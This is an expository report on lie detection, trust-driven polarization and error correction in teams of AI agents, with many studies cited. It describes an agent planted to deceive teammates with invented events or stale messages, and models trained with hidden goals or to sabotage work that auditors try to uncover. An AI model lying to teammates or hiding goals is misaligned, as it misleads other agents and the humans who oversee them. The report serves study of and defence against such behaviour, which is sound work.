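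The benchmark measures how often a model lies, but it is much less reliable about any single statement. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic result matched theirs 86.4% of the time. If a test had this accuracy on both lies and honest statements, and one claim in twenty were a lie, only about a quarter of the claims it flagged would be lies. So a flag is a good reason to check a claim, but not to punish the agent that made it.

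*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, a 2026 study that reuses the benchmark, samples three answers under pressure and three without, and takes the majority answer from each set. When Claude independently labelled 210 of the answers, it agreed with the study's judge model on 89.5%. In half of the 22 disagreements, the two models labelled the answer as asserting opposite versions of the fact, which is enough to shift any measured lie rate by a few percentage points. The study also found that one retrained model had a low lie rate partly because about a third of its reasoning under pressure never finished. A designer should therefore check that an agent that rarely lies is still answering the question.

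### What "belief" means here

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant. The paper samples five answers to each question and discards questions on which the assistant gets the facts wrong.

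This check only compares one answer with another, but we infer people's beliefs in much the same way, from what they do and from what they say to a friend when they have nothing to gain. Even if we don't call the agent's first answer a belief, a contradiction between the two answers shows that its statement depended on something other than the evidence, which gives a team reason to distrust the statement.

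Agreement between the answers is much weaker evidence of honesty. A model trained to repeat a falsehood in every setting will give the same false answer twice and count as honest. The pressure might also change what a model believes, not just what it says. Ren and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding prompts that offer new evidence. In an investigation, a designer would have to give a fresh copy of agent 2 the same log and ask it the neutral question. The copy's answer shows what the model concludes from the log without the pressure, but not necessarily what agent 2 believed when it wrote its report.

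Asking the model whether it lied has a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o this in a way meant to release it from its role, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive. This supports the labels, but the answers come from the same model, which could deny having lied if it is still being deceptive.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models used in earlier tests of lie detectors did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said. For stronger evidence of lying, they built 13 models with hidden beliefs, confirmed each belief in the model's written reasoning, and showed that it carried over to new tasks. They then tested four lie detectors, which used the model's reasoning, its output probabilities or its internal activations. In tests of prompted lies across 31 models, all four worked better on more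 capable models. But they conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Another approach is to look at what the agent does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether the probability a model states is the belief behind its choices. If so, that probability should already reflect all the model's information about the outcome, and a prediction based on it should not improve when the model's choice is added.

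Suppose an agent investigates 200 failures and each time says there is a 70% chance that an update was the cause. It undoes the update in 100 cases and keeps it in the other 100. The update was the cause in 90 of the first group and 50 of the second. The agent's stated 70% was right on average, but its choices show that it could distinguish the two groups, so it did not believe 70% in every case. The test can't show whether the agent was hiding something or was merely bad at putting its beliefs into numbers. An agent that chose at random would pass the test. The test also needs many decisions whose outcomes someone later learns, so it can't show whether agent 2 lied about one update.

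## How belief checks can drive investigators apart

A checker that compares a claim with its own beliefs can also use the result to rate the source. If a source denies something the checker is fairly sure of, the source is probably less reliable than the checker thought. This works well when the checker is right, for example in believing that the Earth is round. But when the team disagrees about the belief, two agents can hear the same reports, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and end up disagreeing more than before.

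### One source, two listeners

Let X be the claim that the errors began after the update. One agent believes X with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Both encounter a new source, which they think is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or bad (wrong 90% of the time). The source denies X.

By the first agent's lights, a good source would deny X with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26,

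and a bad source would deny it with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The two kinds of source were equally likely, so the first agent's trust (its probability that the source is good) falls from 0.5 to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.74) = 0.26. For the second agent the two numbers are swapped, so its trust rises to 0.74. Neither agent changes its mind about X, because a source equally likely to be good or bad is right half the time overall, which makes its denial no evidence either way.

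Next, the source asserts Y, the claim that a disk was full. Both agents had given Y a probability of 0.5, so each agent's new probability for Y equals the probability it gives to the source being right. That is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.31 for the first agent and 0.69 for the second.

The agents now disagree about the disk, although neither had an opinion about it before, both have heard the same single report, and neither has made an error in reasoning. They will disagree in the same way about anything else the source says on a subject new to them.

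### Worse than chance, or merely useless

The calculation assumes that the source may be less reliable than chance. An agent that thinks a source is usually wrong will treat that source's assertion of Y as evidence against Y.

Suppose instead that a bad source is uninformative, meaning it is right half the time. After the denial of X, the first agent's trust is 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5) = 0.34, and the second's is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5) = 0.60. They still trust the source to different degrees, but when it asserts Y, both become more confident in Y, moving to 0.64 and 0.74. With trust t, the source's expected accuracy is 0.9t + 0.5(1 − t), which is never below 0.5, so the same report cannot push the two agents in opposite directions on Y. Their beliefs in X also both fall after the denial, from 0.8 to 0.63 and from 0.2 to 0.10.

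A designer could get this result by never letting the agents treat a source as worse than chance. They would then learn nothing from the few sources that are reliably wrong, such as a tool that swaps "before" and "after", but they would lose little with most sources. The wording of the question also matters. If the agents ask when the first error occurred, rather than whether it came before or after the update, they learn very little about the right answer by distrusting the one they get.

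### Olsson's model of deliberation

*A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson 2013) describes Laputa, a program in which agents discuss whether a single proposition is true. Each agent has a degree of belief in the proposition. For each source, it also has a probability distribution over how often that source is right, and its trust in the source is the mean of that distribution. A message for the proposition multiplies the agent's odds on it by trust/(1 − trust), and a message against it divides them by the same factor. An agent counts as trusting a source if its trust is above 0.5.

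| | Message fits the agent's belief | Message conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | Belief strengthens, trust rises | Belief weakens, trust falls |
| Distrusted source | Belief weakens, trust rises | Belief strengthens, trust falls |

In the bottom right cell, each disagreement from a distrusted source makes the agent surer of its belief and less trusting of the source, so the next disagreement has a larger effect.

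Olsson simulated groups whose members all leaned slightly towards a proposition and argued without gathering new evidence. When they trusted one another and argued only for what they believed, nearly all became almost certain of the proposition within ten rounds, and the same would happen if it were false. When they argued sincerely but distrusted one another, they typically split into two camps. They also split when they trusted one another but argued for the opposite of what they believed.

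Belief checks can drive two sincere agents apart. In one of Olsson's runs, each agent speaks only if its belief in one side exceeds 0.58, and each starts with trust of 0.38 in the other agent. Suppose their beliefs start at 0.70 and 0.60, and their trust stays fixed to simplify the arithmetic.

1. Both argue for the proposition. Each takes this as evidence against it, and they fall to 0.59 and 0.48.
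2. The first agent is still above 0.58 and argues for it again. The second falls to 0.36.
3. The second now argues against it. The first takes that as evidence in favour and returns to 0.70.

From here each argument makes the other agent more certain of the opposite, although they began on the same side.

### When belief and trust are separate numbers

In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) argues that such splits can be rational because the agents follow Bayes' rule. In his main example, a source repeatedly asserts a proposition to which Mary initially assigns a probability of 0.75 and John 0.25. Both start with trust in the source centred on 0.5. After 20 rounds, Mary is almost certain that the proposition is true and John that it is false.

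Full Bayesian reasoning would not give this result. John and Mary both think the source equally likely to err in either direction, so any run of assertions is as probable if the proposition is false as if it is true, and neither should change their belief in the proposition. Their beliefs change because the model stores belief and trust as separate numbers and does not record how they are connected. Mary has reason to trust the source only if the proposition is true. The model lets her use her belief to raise her trust, and then use the higher trust to raise her belief, so she counts her own opinion as evidence for itself.

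The effect can reverse the direction in which an agent should revise its belief. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of a claim and gives a source starting trust of 0.67, with higher accuracies more probable than lower ones (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1). The source then denies the claim several times, each time on independent evidence.

| Denials heard | Belief in Olsson's model | Belief after weighing all the denials together |
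|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

In the model, trust drops to 0.52 after one denial and 0.43 after two, so the third denial counts as support. Any system that keeps a trust score and a belief but discards the reports behind them will make this mistake. Keeping the reports and recalculating from the start avoids it, but requires more storage and some computation. It would not prevent the split over Y, which doesn't depend on discarding reports.

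Olsson also points out that a split can bring a group closer to the truth on average. If Mary starts at 0.75 and John at 0.10, and the proposition is true, their average belief in it rises from 0.425 to 0.5 as they move to opposite extremes. This does little to help operators who must decide whether to undo an update, since they now have two agents who are certain of opposite things.

### Larger networks

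Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, used Olsson's rule to separate the effect of rating sources from the effect of talking to them. Their networks had 30, 60 or 90 agents, each linked to a few neighbours, with occasional long-distance links. Every agent started out 50% sure of a single claim. In each of 50 steps, it had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world, and this evidence was correct 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. An agent that was more than 80% sure the claim was true, or more than 80% sure it was false, sometimes told its neighbours so.

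In half the simulations, agents adjusted their trust by Olsson's rule, starting from the same trust as in the table above. In the other half, trust stayed fixed at 0.66. Each agent also had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated.

Adjusting trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, while communication improved accuracy when the evidence was good and reduced it when the evidence was poor. Both made splits more common, where a split meant that at least one agent was over 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was equally sure it was false. Communication increased splits much more than adjusting trust did in most settings, and the two together could increase them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Splits were also more common in larger networks.

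Isolated agents with fixed trust never split, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because they could hardly have reached either extreme. With trust of 0.66, an agent needs a surplus of 11 reports on one side to become 99.9% sure, and an isolated agent received only about five reports in a run. Hahn and colleagues still found the general pattern when they measured the largest gap between neighbouring beliefs instead, and when they gave the agents five times as much evidence.

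Agents with fixed trust can split because they treat their neighbours' opinions as fresh evidence. Three misleading reports are enough to raise an agent's confidence in the wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.88, at which point it starts telling its neighbours. If evidence is correct 55% of the time, an agent's first three reports are all misleading in 9% of cases, or about eight agents out of 90. A neighbour who believes one of these agents may repeat the claim back, and the agent will count that as confirmation.

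### Splitting over shared data

The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model split in this way even though they share all their data, not just their conclusions. They choose between two actions, A and B, such as two treatments. Everyone knows that A works half the time, but not whether B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Agents who think B is better try it several times in each round and report the results to everyone. The rest use A, which produces no new information.

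An agent fully accepts its own results but discounts those of agents who disagree with it. If E is the reported evidence and H the hypothesis that B is better, its new belief in H is

P(H given E) × c + P(H given not-E) × (1 − c),

where c is its confidence that E really occurred. Confidence falls as the distance d between the two agents' beliefs grows, at a rate set by a multiplier m. Once m × d reaches 1, the agent ignores the report. With m = 2, for example, it ignores anyone whose belief differs from its own by 0.5 or more.

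O'Connor and Weatherall describe two agents with credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The first tries B ten times and succeeds seven times, raising its credence to 0.88. The second would rise to 0.68 if it fully trusted this result, but it discounts the report and rises only to 0.45. Both move towards the truth, but the gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will discount the next report more heavily.

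Across all the settings tested, half the simulations ended in a permanent split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. These shares depend on the chosen settings, and a group counted as split even if only one member held out. Without discounting, every group reached agreement. At m = 1, every group also reached agreement but took two or three times as long.

These splits can happen even if no agent treats a source as worse than chance, because an agent that ignores the other side can get stuck. In a second version of the model, agents did treat reports from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite. Splits became slightly more common, and more agents usually ended up with the false belief.

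O'Connor and Weatherall apply the model to Lyme disease, where doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's research. The model shows that such distrust is enough to produce a lasting split, but not that it caused this one. The model's agents are all honest and equally competent, so it also leaves out any benefit from distrust. When some sources are biased, a team that can't discount them may do worse than one that can.

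### What the remedies cost

The team could rate sources only on questions that someone has settled independently. In the example, neither agent would change its trust after the denial of X, so the assertion of Y would leave both at 0.5. If an accurate log later showed that X was true, both would lower their trust to 0.1, and a later assertion of Y would take both to 0.18. They would then agree about the source, whatever they had believed about X.

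This method causes delay, and the team learns nothing from the source in the meantime. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) add that it treats the final answer as completely reliable, which raises the question of how anyone knows that it is. In practice, an accurate clock is reliable enough to provide that answer, but an expert's opinion may not be.

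Sharing the raw evidence lets agents judge a claim without relying on the source's word. It also prevents double counting if each item is labelled with its origin. But agents have to read it all, which uses up the context that the team saved by dividing the work. Sharing also does not help an agent that distrusts whoever collected the data, as O'Connor and Weatherall's model shows. It would be better to let that agent collect some data itself, by querying the server or running the test. In the model, agents always accept their own results, and the sceptics keep their view partly because they never try B.

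Freezing trust scores during a dispute takes little work, but the team has to freeze them at their values from before the dispute. If it freezes them after the source has denied X, it preserves scores of 0.26 and 0.74, and the agents will still split over Y. Freezing also protects a source that the dispute has exposed as a liar, so the team should make an exception when it has independent proof that the source lied.

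Keeping trust fixed can also slow a team down. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 communicating agents. Agents that adjusted their trust were closer to the truth at first, but agents with fixed trust caught up. When the evidence was correct 66% of the time, the fixed-trust agents overtook the others, because more of the networks that adjusted trust had settled into lasting splits. Adjusting trust could therefore be the better choice for an investigation that must end within minutes.

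Freezing trust doesn't guarantee agreement either. In Hahn and colleagues' model, agents split even with fixed trust, and Olsson reports that switching off trust updates in his model slows a split without preventing it. Agents who already distrust one another when trust is frozen can keep treating each other's arguments as evidence for the opposite.

### Signs of a split

The team's average belief is a poor warning sign that agents' beliefs are diverging. The average for Y was 0.5 both before and after the source's report, even though the two agents moved 0.38 apart. An auditor needs each agent's belief and trust scores, recorded before and after each report.

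The clearest sign is that trust scores cluster by conclusion. Suppose the agents who think the update caused the failure and those who don't each give their own camp an average trust of 0.8 and the other camp 0.3. The auditor should then look at how both camps rate a source that belongs to neither, such as the log reader. If both have seen the same reports from it but one camp rates it 0.26 and the other 0.74, they are probably rating it by whether it agrees with them.

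Another warning is agents reacting in opposite ways to the same report, particularly on a subject where they had not disagreed before. A dispute may also spread, so that an agent's view on the update predicts its view on the disk. The auditor can also sort the agents' beliefs and watch the largest gap. Beliefs of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90 have a gap of 0.60 between 0.20 and 0.80, and if that gap grows while no new evidence is coming in, the agents are probably reacting to one another. In a split like O'Connor and Weatherall's, the beliefs may instead stop moving, with one camp no longer responding to new results or gathering any of its own.

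Clustered trust scores can also be correct. If one camp relies on three agents with slow clocks, the other camp should rate those agents poorly. The auditor can check by comparing the scores with the agents' records on questions since settled. If the agents in both camps have equally good records, the low scores reflect the disagreement, and the team should reset them.

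## Correction by other agents

To settle when the errors began, an agent has to challenge agent 2's claim, and agent 2 has to produce its log or withdraw the claim. Resetting the trust scores doesn't settle this question.

### From challenge to withdrawal

A correction has four steps.

1. An agent challenges a particular claim and gives a reason, for example that agent 2's log shows a reply before the request that prompted it.
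2. The source supplies its evidence or withdraws the claim.
3. If the source supplies evidence, the challenger or another agent examines it and decides whether the claim stands.
4. If the claim falls, the team reopens every conclusion that rested on it.

The challenger should have to give a reason, because making a challenge otherwise takes almost no effort. An agent that answered every report with "are you sure?" would stop the work and could make sources withdraw true claims. The models in *Silent Dissent*, for example, gave in to peers who were wrong. A withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the claim was false, unless the source says what was wrong with it.

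An explanation can also let the team keep part of a claim. If agent 2 says that its clock was forty minutes slow, the team can correct 08:50 to 09:30 instead of discarding the report.

### Recording what each conclusion rests on

The team can tell which conclusions to reopen only if it has recorded which claims each conclusion was based on. Here is a hypothetical chain of three claims.

| Claim | Source | Rests on |
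|---|---|---|
| A. The errors began at 08:50 | Agent 2 | Its own log |
| B. The update did not cause the failure | Agent 4 | A, and the installation time of 09:00 |
| C. Undoing the update will not restore the service | Agent 5 | B |

When agent 2 withdraws A, the team follows the last column from A to B and from B to C, and reopens B and C. The withdrawal doesn't make either claim false. The update may still not be at fault, but the team no longer has a reason to think so.

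B and C would still be supported if agent 4 had also found that a server without the update failed in the same way, because that finding is enough to support B on its own. The record therefore has to group premises into sets that are each sufficient for the conclusion. If agent 4 had listed A, the installation time and the other server without grouping them, nobody could tell whether B needs all three.

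Circular support is harder to spot. Agent 2 might defend A by pointing out that agent 4 has also cleared the update of blame. But agent 4 did so because of A, so A and B would be supporting each other. To avoid this, the team should start from direct observations that nobody has successfully challenged and accept only what it can build from them. The procedure for finding the grounded set works similarly.

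Agents also repeat one another's claims, and a repeated claim can look like a new one. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) address this in puzzles about moving objects by putting all testimony on labelled cards. A card for a move that an agent saw can update the object's location, but a card for a message that an agent received can't. The message card also keeps the original sender's name. A summary card links back to the same agent's other cards, so it doesn't count as further evidence.

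Labels like these are easy to apply to puzzles with a fixed set of possible events. In an ordinary investigation, language models write their conclusions in prose, and each agent has to list the claims it relied on. If agent 4 leaves A off its list, B will stand even after A is withdrawn, but if it lists everything it has read, B will be reopened whenever any agent withdraws a claim.

Trust scores need the same treatment. If the team marked agent 1 down for contradicting A, it should reverse that change when A falls.

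### Five witnesses, one of them lying

Yan and colleagues used their puzzle framework, TIDE, to measure how much damage one false witness does. In one puzzle, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Five agents play the characters, and each sees only part of the story. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, but neither knows that it is the last. The four agents other than Hannah together have enough information to work out where the turnip ends up, but none of them can do so alone.

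There are 120 such puzzles, and every team ran each one twice. In the honest version, all five agents report what they saw. In the deceptive version, one agent that saw the last move, here Hannah, tries to convince the others that the previous location is the current one. She might invent a further move, claim to have watched longer than she did, or present an old message as a new one. Each kind of lie appears in 40 puzzles.

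The agents vote privately, first based on their own observations, then after reading everyone's testimony, and then after each of three rounds of discussion. In both versions, Yan and colleagues excluded the key witness's vote and counted three of the other four as a majority. They ran each version 360 times in total, across teams built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

| Final result | All honest | One deceiver |
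|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| Majority for another location | 0.56% | 0.28% |
| No consensus, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.50% | 42.22% |

The fall from 72.50% to 14.17% overstates how badly the agents reasoned. Yan and colleagues built the deceptive puzzles so that exactly two accounts fit the testimony, one in which the deceiver is unreliable and one in which the honest witness to the last move is. The agents knew that at most one of them might be unreliable, but not which one. They were told to vote "unknown" when the evidence allowed more than one location, so a careful team would often have ended with no consensus. The clearer failure is that 43.33% of the teams settled on the false location.

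About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities between the honest and deceptive versions had appeared once the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then made both kinds of team more decisive, raising correct majorities by 10.83 percentage points in the honest version and false majorities by 15.83 points in the deceptive one.

Yan and colleagues found that the three agents that had not seen the last move mentioned the two witnesses about equally often, so the honest witness's evidence did reach them. But their adoption rate reached 70.7% for the deceiver's location, compared with 25.4% for the honest witness's. Of the agents whose messages drew only on the true testimony in the first round, 82.87% had picked up the false testimony by the second, while only 38.31% moved the other way. Among agents that had picked up both, fewer than 45% voted for the truth.

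Yan and colleagues had the models do little reasoning before they answered, setting GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 to low reasoning effort and switching reasoning off for DeepSeek-v4-pro. Higher settings might well improve on 72.50% in the honest version, where the evidence determines the answer. In the deceptive version, more reasoning can't show who is lying, so it should at most turn false majorities into "unknown". A model that did well with honest agents could still do badly with deceptive ones. Grok-4.5 had the most correct majorities in the honest version but the fewest in the deceptive one, a fall of 79.17 points.

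### When the deceiver leaves

Yan and colleagues tested whether removing a liar helps a team by having the key witness leave after testifying but before the discussion, using only GPT-5.5. The remaining four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 puzzles when the witness had said nothing useful, and in a similar number when it had testified truthfully. When it had testified falsely, they did so in 37, close to the result when the deceiver stayed for the discussion.

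Agents that had never lied kept repeating the false claim. In the last round, 273 of them still cited the absent witness's testimony, and 197 of those adopted its location. Removing a source therefore does very little unless the team also removes its claim and re-examines whatever the others have based on it. The difference between 37 and 93 is a rough estimate of how much a complete withdrawal before the discussion could help. A later withdrawal would probably help less, since the agents would already have read the claim and argued from it. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether agents can disregard testimony they have read.

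### When outsiders check the discussion

Yan and colleagues also added three observers that had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a correct majority in 32 runs, about the same as the participants' 31, but they chose the false location in only 18, compared with the participants' 51. When they took part in the discussion, correct and false majorities both became rarer, and false ones fell by 90% overall. The voting rule may explain some of both declines, because a majority of all seven needs four votes, so if the three observers answer "unknown", all four participants have to agree.

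Yan and colleagues call the observers "cautious but not corrective". The observers were right to be cautious, because the testimony fit two accounts and they could not look in the pantry. Replacing a false consensus with an admission of ignorance helps an operator who might undo an update by mistake.

Outsiders can do more when they already know the answer. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave teams of language models 108 realistic tasks and planted claims that contradict general knowledge. The planted claims reduced the success rate from 87.47% to 67.70%. Their defence, ARGUS, places a correcting agent on selected channels between the others. It starts with the channels that connect the most agents, then moves to those whose messages best match the misinformation's apparent goal. This improved success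 under attack by about 10%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much ARGUS reduced the planted claims' influence on the final answer (28.17% and 38.24%).

A correcting agent of this kind can recognise a false claim about chemistry or history because its model learned the relevant facts in training, but to recognise that agent 2's clock is slow, it needs the log, an accurate clock, or access to the machine.

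### Why more checkers may add little

Adding checkers catches fewer errors when the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each judge 80% of claims correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong 10.4% of the time. If half of each agent's errors instead come from claims that mislead every agent, such as claims based on the same faulty log, the vote is wrong 13.1% of the time. However many such agents voted, the error rate couldn't fall below 10%, because they would all be wrong about the misleading claims.

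Researchers express this loss as an effective number of votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, every judge counts fully, and if ρ is 1, any number of judges counts as one. For values in between, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many the designer adds.

*SynthAVE* (2026) uses 21 language-model judges to check product labels for online shops. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel is worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding similar judges could not raise that above 2.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

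Choosing different models reduces the correlation between judges but doesn't remove it. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. MiniRep's cap on agents built on the same model therefore deals with only part of the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the shared errors. Designers can't safely assume that models with different names are independent, and should measure how often the models fail together on claims with known answers.

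A panel can still be more accurate than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* was. But how much a panel gains depends on its members, and Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found almost no gain. They gave 16 small language models a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues then tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time.

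The highest-scoring of ten juries beat Phi-4 alone by 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 of the 64,824 judgments, and took three times the work. That gain is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points. The worst jury scored 88.82%, below Phi-4 alone. Laddha and colleagues explain that the best judges make mostly the same mistakes, so a vote could correct little.

Judges scored lower when they discussed their verdicts. In one version, three copies of a model gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. The best such team scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for the same model alone. The best team of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can easily replace a right one.

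### When a critic's arguments help

An agent that checks an answer can give a reason as well as a vote. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argue for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also made this decision after seeing only the first model's answer and arguments.

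Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
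| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. The rate of these mistaken approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 points.

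Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's arguments instead of taking its word. In the three successful pairings, judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the answer for themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed cases where a full debate took place. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did this in 82% of cases without a critic but only 31% with one, where it had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The study can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairings and the two conditions either both held or both failed in each.

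Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, not from later rebuttals. For a team that pays for every message, one independent criticism followed by a check is therefore a better starting point than several rounds of debate.

This result doesn't contradict the one about juries, because the tasks differ. Laddha and colleagues' judges were given the correct answer and mostly had to compare it with the student's, so the other judges had little to add. Elasky and colleagues' judges had no answer key, and their critic was a stronger model that could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program fails. The two studies also use different measures, so the 0.06 points and the 14 aren't directly comparable.

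An investigation is more like the critic study, since it also has no answer key. But there may be no way to check an argument in an investigation. A judge can run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, whereas the agents in TIDE could not go back and watch the turnip.

### Combining the findings of parallel investigators

Agents can also correct one another's errors by investigating separately and pooling their findings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) described an agent that investigates other language models for hidden goals. The researchers tested it on a model they had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Four human teams had already faced the same challenge in Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity.

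Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent found the goal 13% of the time. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. The researchers then ran many copies in parallel and had a further layer of the system combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

A majority vote could hardly have done this, since most runs miss the goal. Pooling findings lets the investigators use a lead that only one run found, and they can still test it on the model.

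If the runs were independent and the system always recognised a correct finding, four runs would reach 43% and ten would reach 75%. A success rate of 42% from many runs therefore suggests that the runs often follow the same false leads, or that correct findings are hard to tell from wrong ones. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agent on the same challenge it used for testing, and that deliberately implanted goals may not resemble those that arise by accident.

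In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a human auditor working with an auditing agent had examined five models and identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage work. Someone who knew that there were three would have a one in ten chance of guessing which they were. The three models also did not try to hide the sabotage.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, which happened 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, in which another model writes varied texts for the target to continue. These figures aren't comparable with the 13% and 42%, because the models and the rules for success are different.

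AuditBench shows why a team might want a checker that is worse on average. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour. The investigator's overall success rate dropped from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it used chat alone. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs, compared with 60.

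Suppose a team can do two independent runs and recognises a right answer when it sees one. Two runs with chat alone would find the deference 46% of the time and the concern for animals nearly always. One run of each kind would find them 74% and 97% of the time. For these two behaviours, the mixed pair does better on average, even though it includes the investigator that is weaker overall. These figures are optimistic for both pairs, since two runs of ten guesses each produce up to twenty hypotheses, most of them wrong.

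## Correction by human experts

Sometimes a person can check a disputed fact that no agent can. An engineer who maintains the servers could read agent 2's clock herself or recognise a fault she has seen before. She might manage a few dozen such checks a week, while the agents make thousands of claims, so the team has to choose which claims she sees and make each one quick to judge.

### Which claims to check

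Random checks require no theory about where the errors are. If 5% of a source's claims are false, n random checks find at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.95^n.

| Random checks | Chance of finding at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

Twenty random checks that find no errors are weak evidence that a source is reliable, because a source with a 5% error rate would pass all twenty 36% of the time. If only 1% of the claims are false, the team needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one. Random checks are also a poor way to remove errors. If a source has made 1,000 claims and 50 are false, 59 checks will find about three of the false ones.

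In *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources*, Staab (2010) tests sources with prepared questions whose answers the questioner already knows. An expert could answer a set of these questions once, and the team could then put them to every source. This works only if sources can't tell the prepared questions from real ones. Staab also checks sources less often once they have earned trust, which saves time but makes it easier for a source to build trust and then lie.

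Experts find more errors for the same effort when they check claims that the agents disagree about. Suppose a team of agents has made 200 claims, of which 10 are false. The agents disagree about 30 claims, including 6 of the false ones. Checking 20 disputed claims will find four errors on average, compared with one for 20 random claims. But checking only disputed claims will miss the other four errors, because all the agents share them.

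The team can also start with the claims that many conclusions rest on. A claim with a 10% chance of being false that supports one conclusion puts 0.1 conclusions at risk on average. A claim with a 3% chance of being false that supports twelve conclusions puts 0.36 at risk, so the expert should see it first, even though it is more likely to be true. The count should leave out conclusions that have enough support without the claim. Dividing the number at risk by the time a check takes also makes sense. An error in Agent 2's clock may affect only two conclusions, but if reading the clock takes a minute, that check should probably go to the top of the list.

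The expert should spend most of their time on important claims, especially disputed ones. But a source that knows this can lie safely about everything else, so some checks should stay random. Five random checks per investigation would be enough to reach 59 after twelve investigations.

### Reducing an argument to one disputed claim

Some claims are too big for an expert to check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two agents argue until they reach something a person can judge.

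1. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss.

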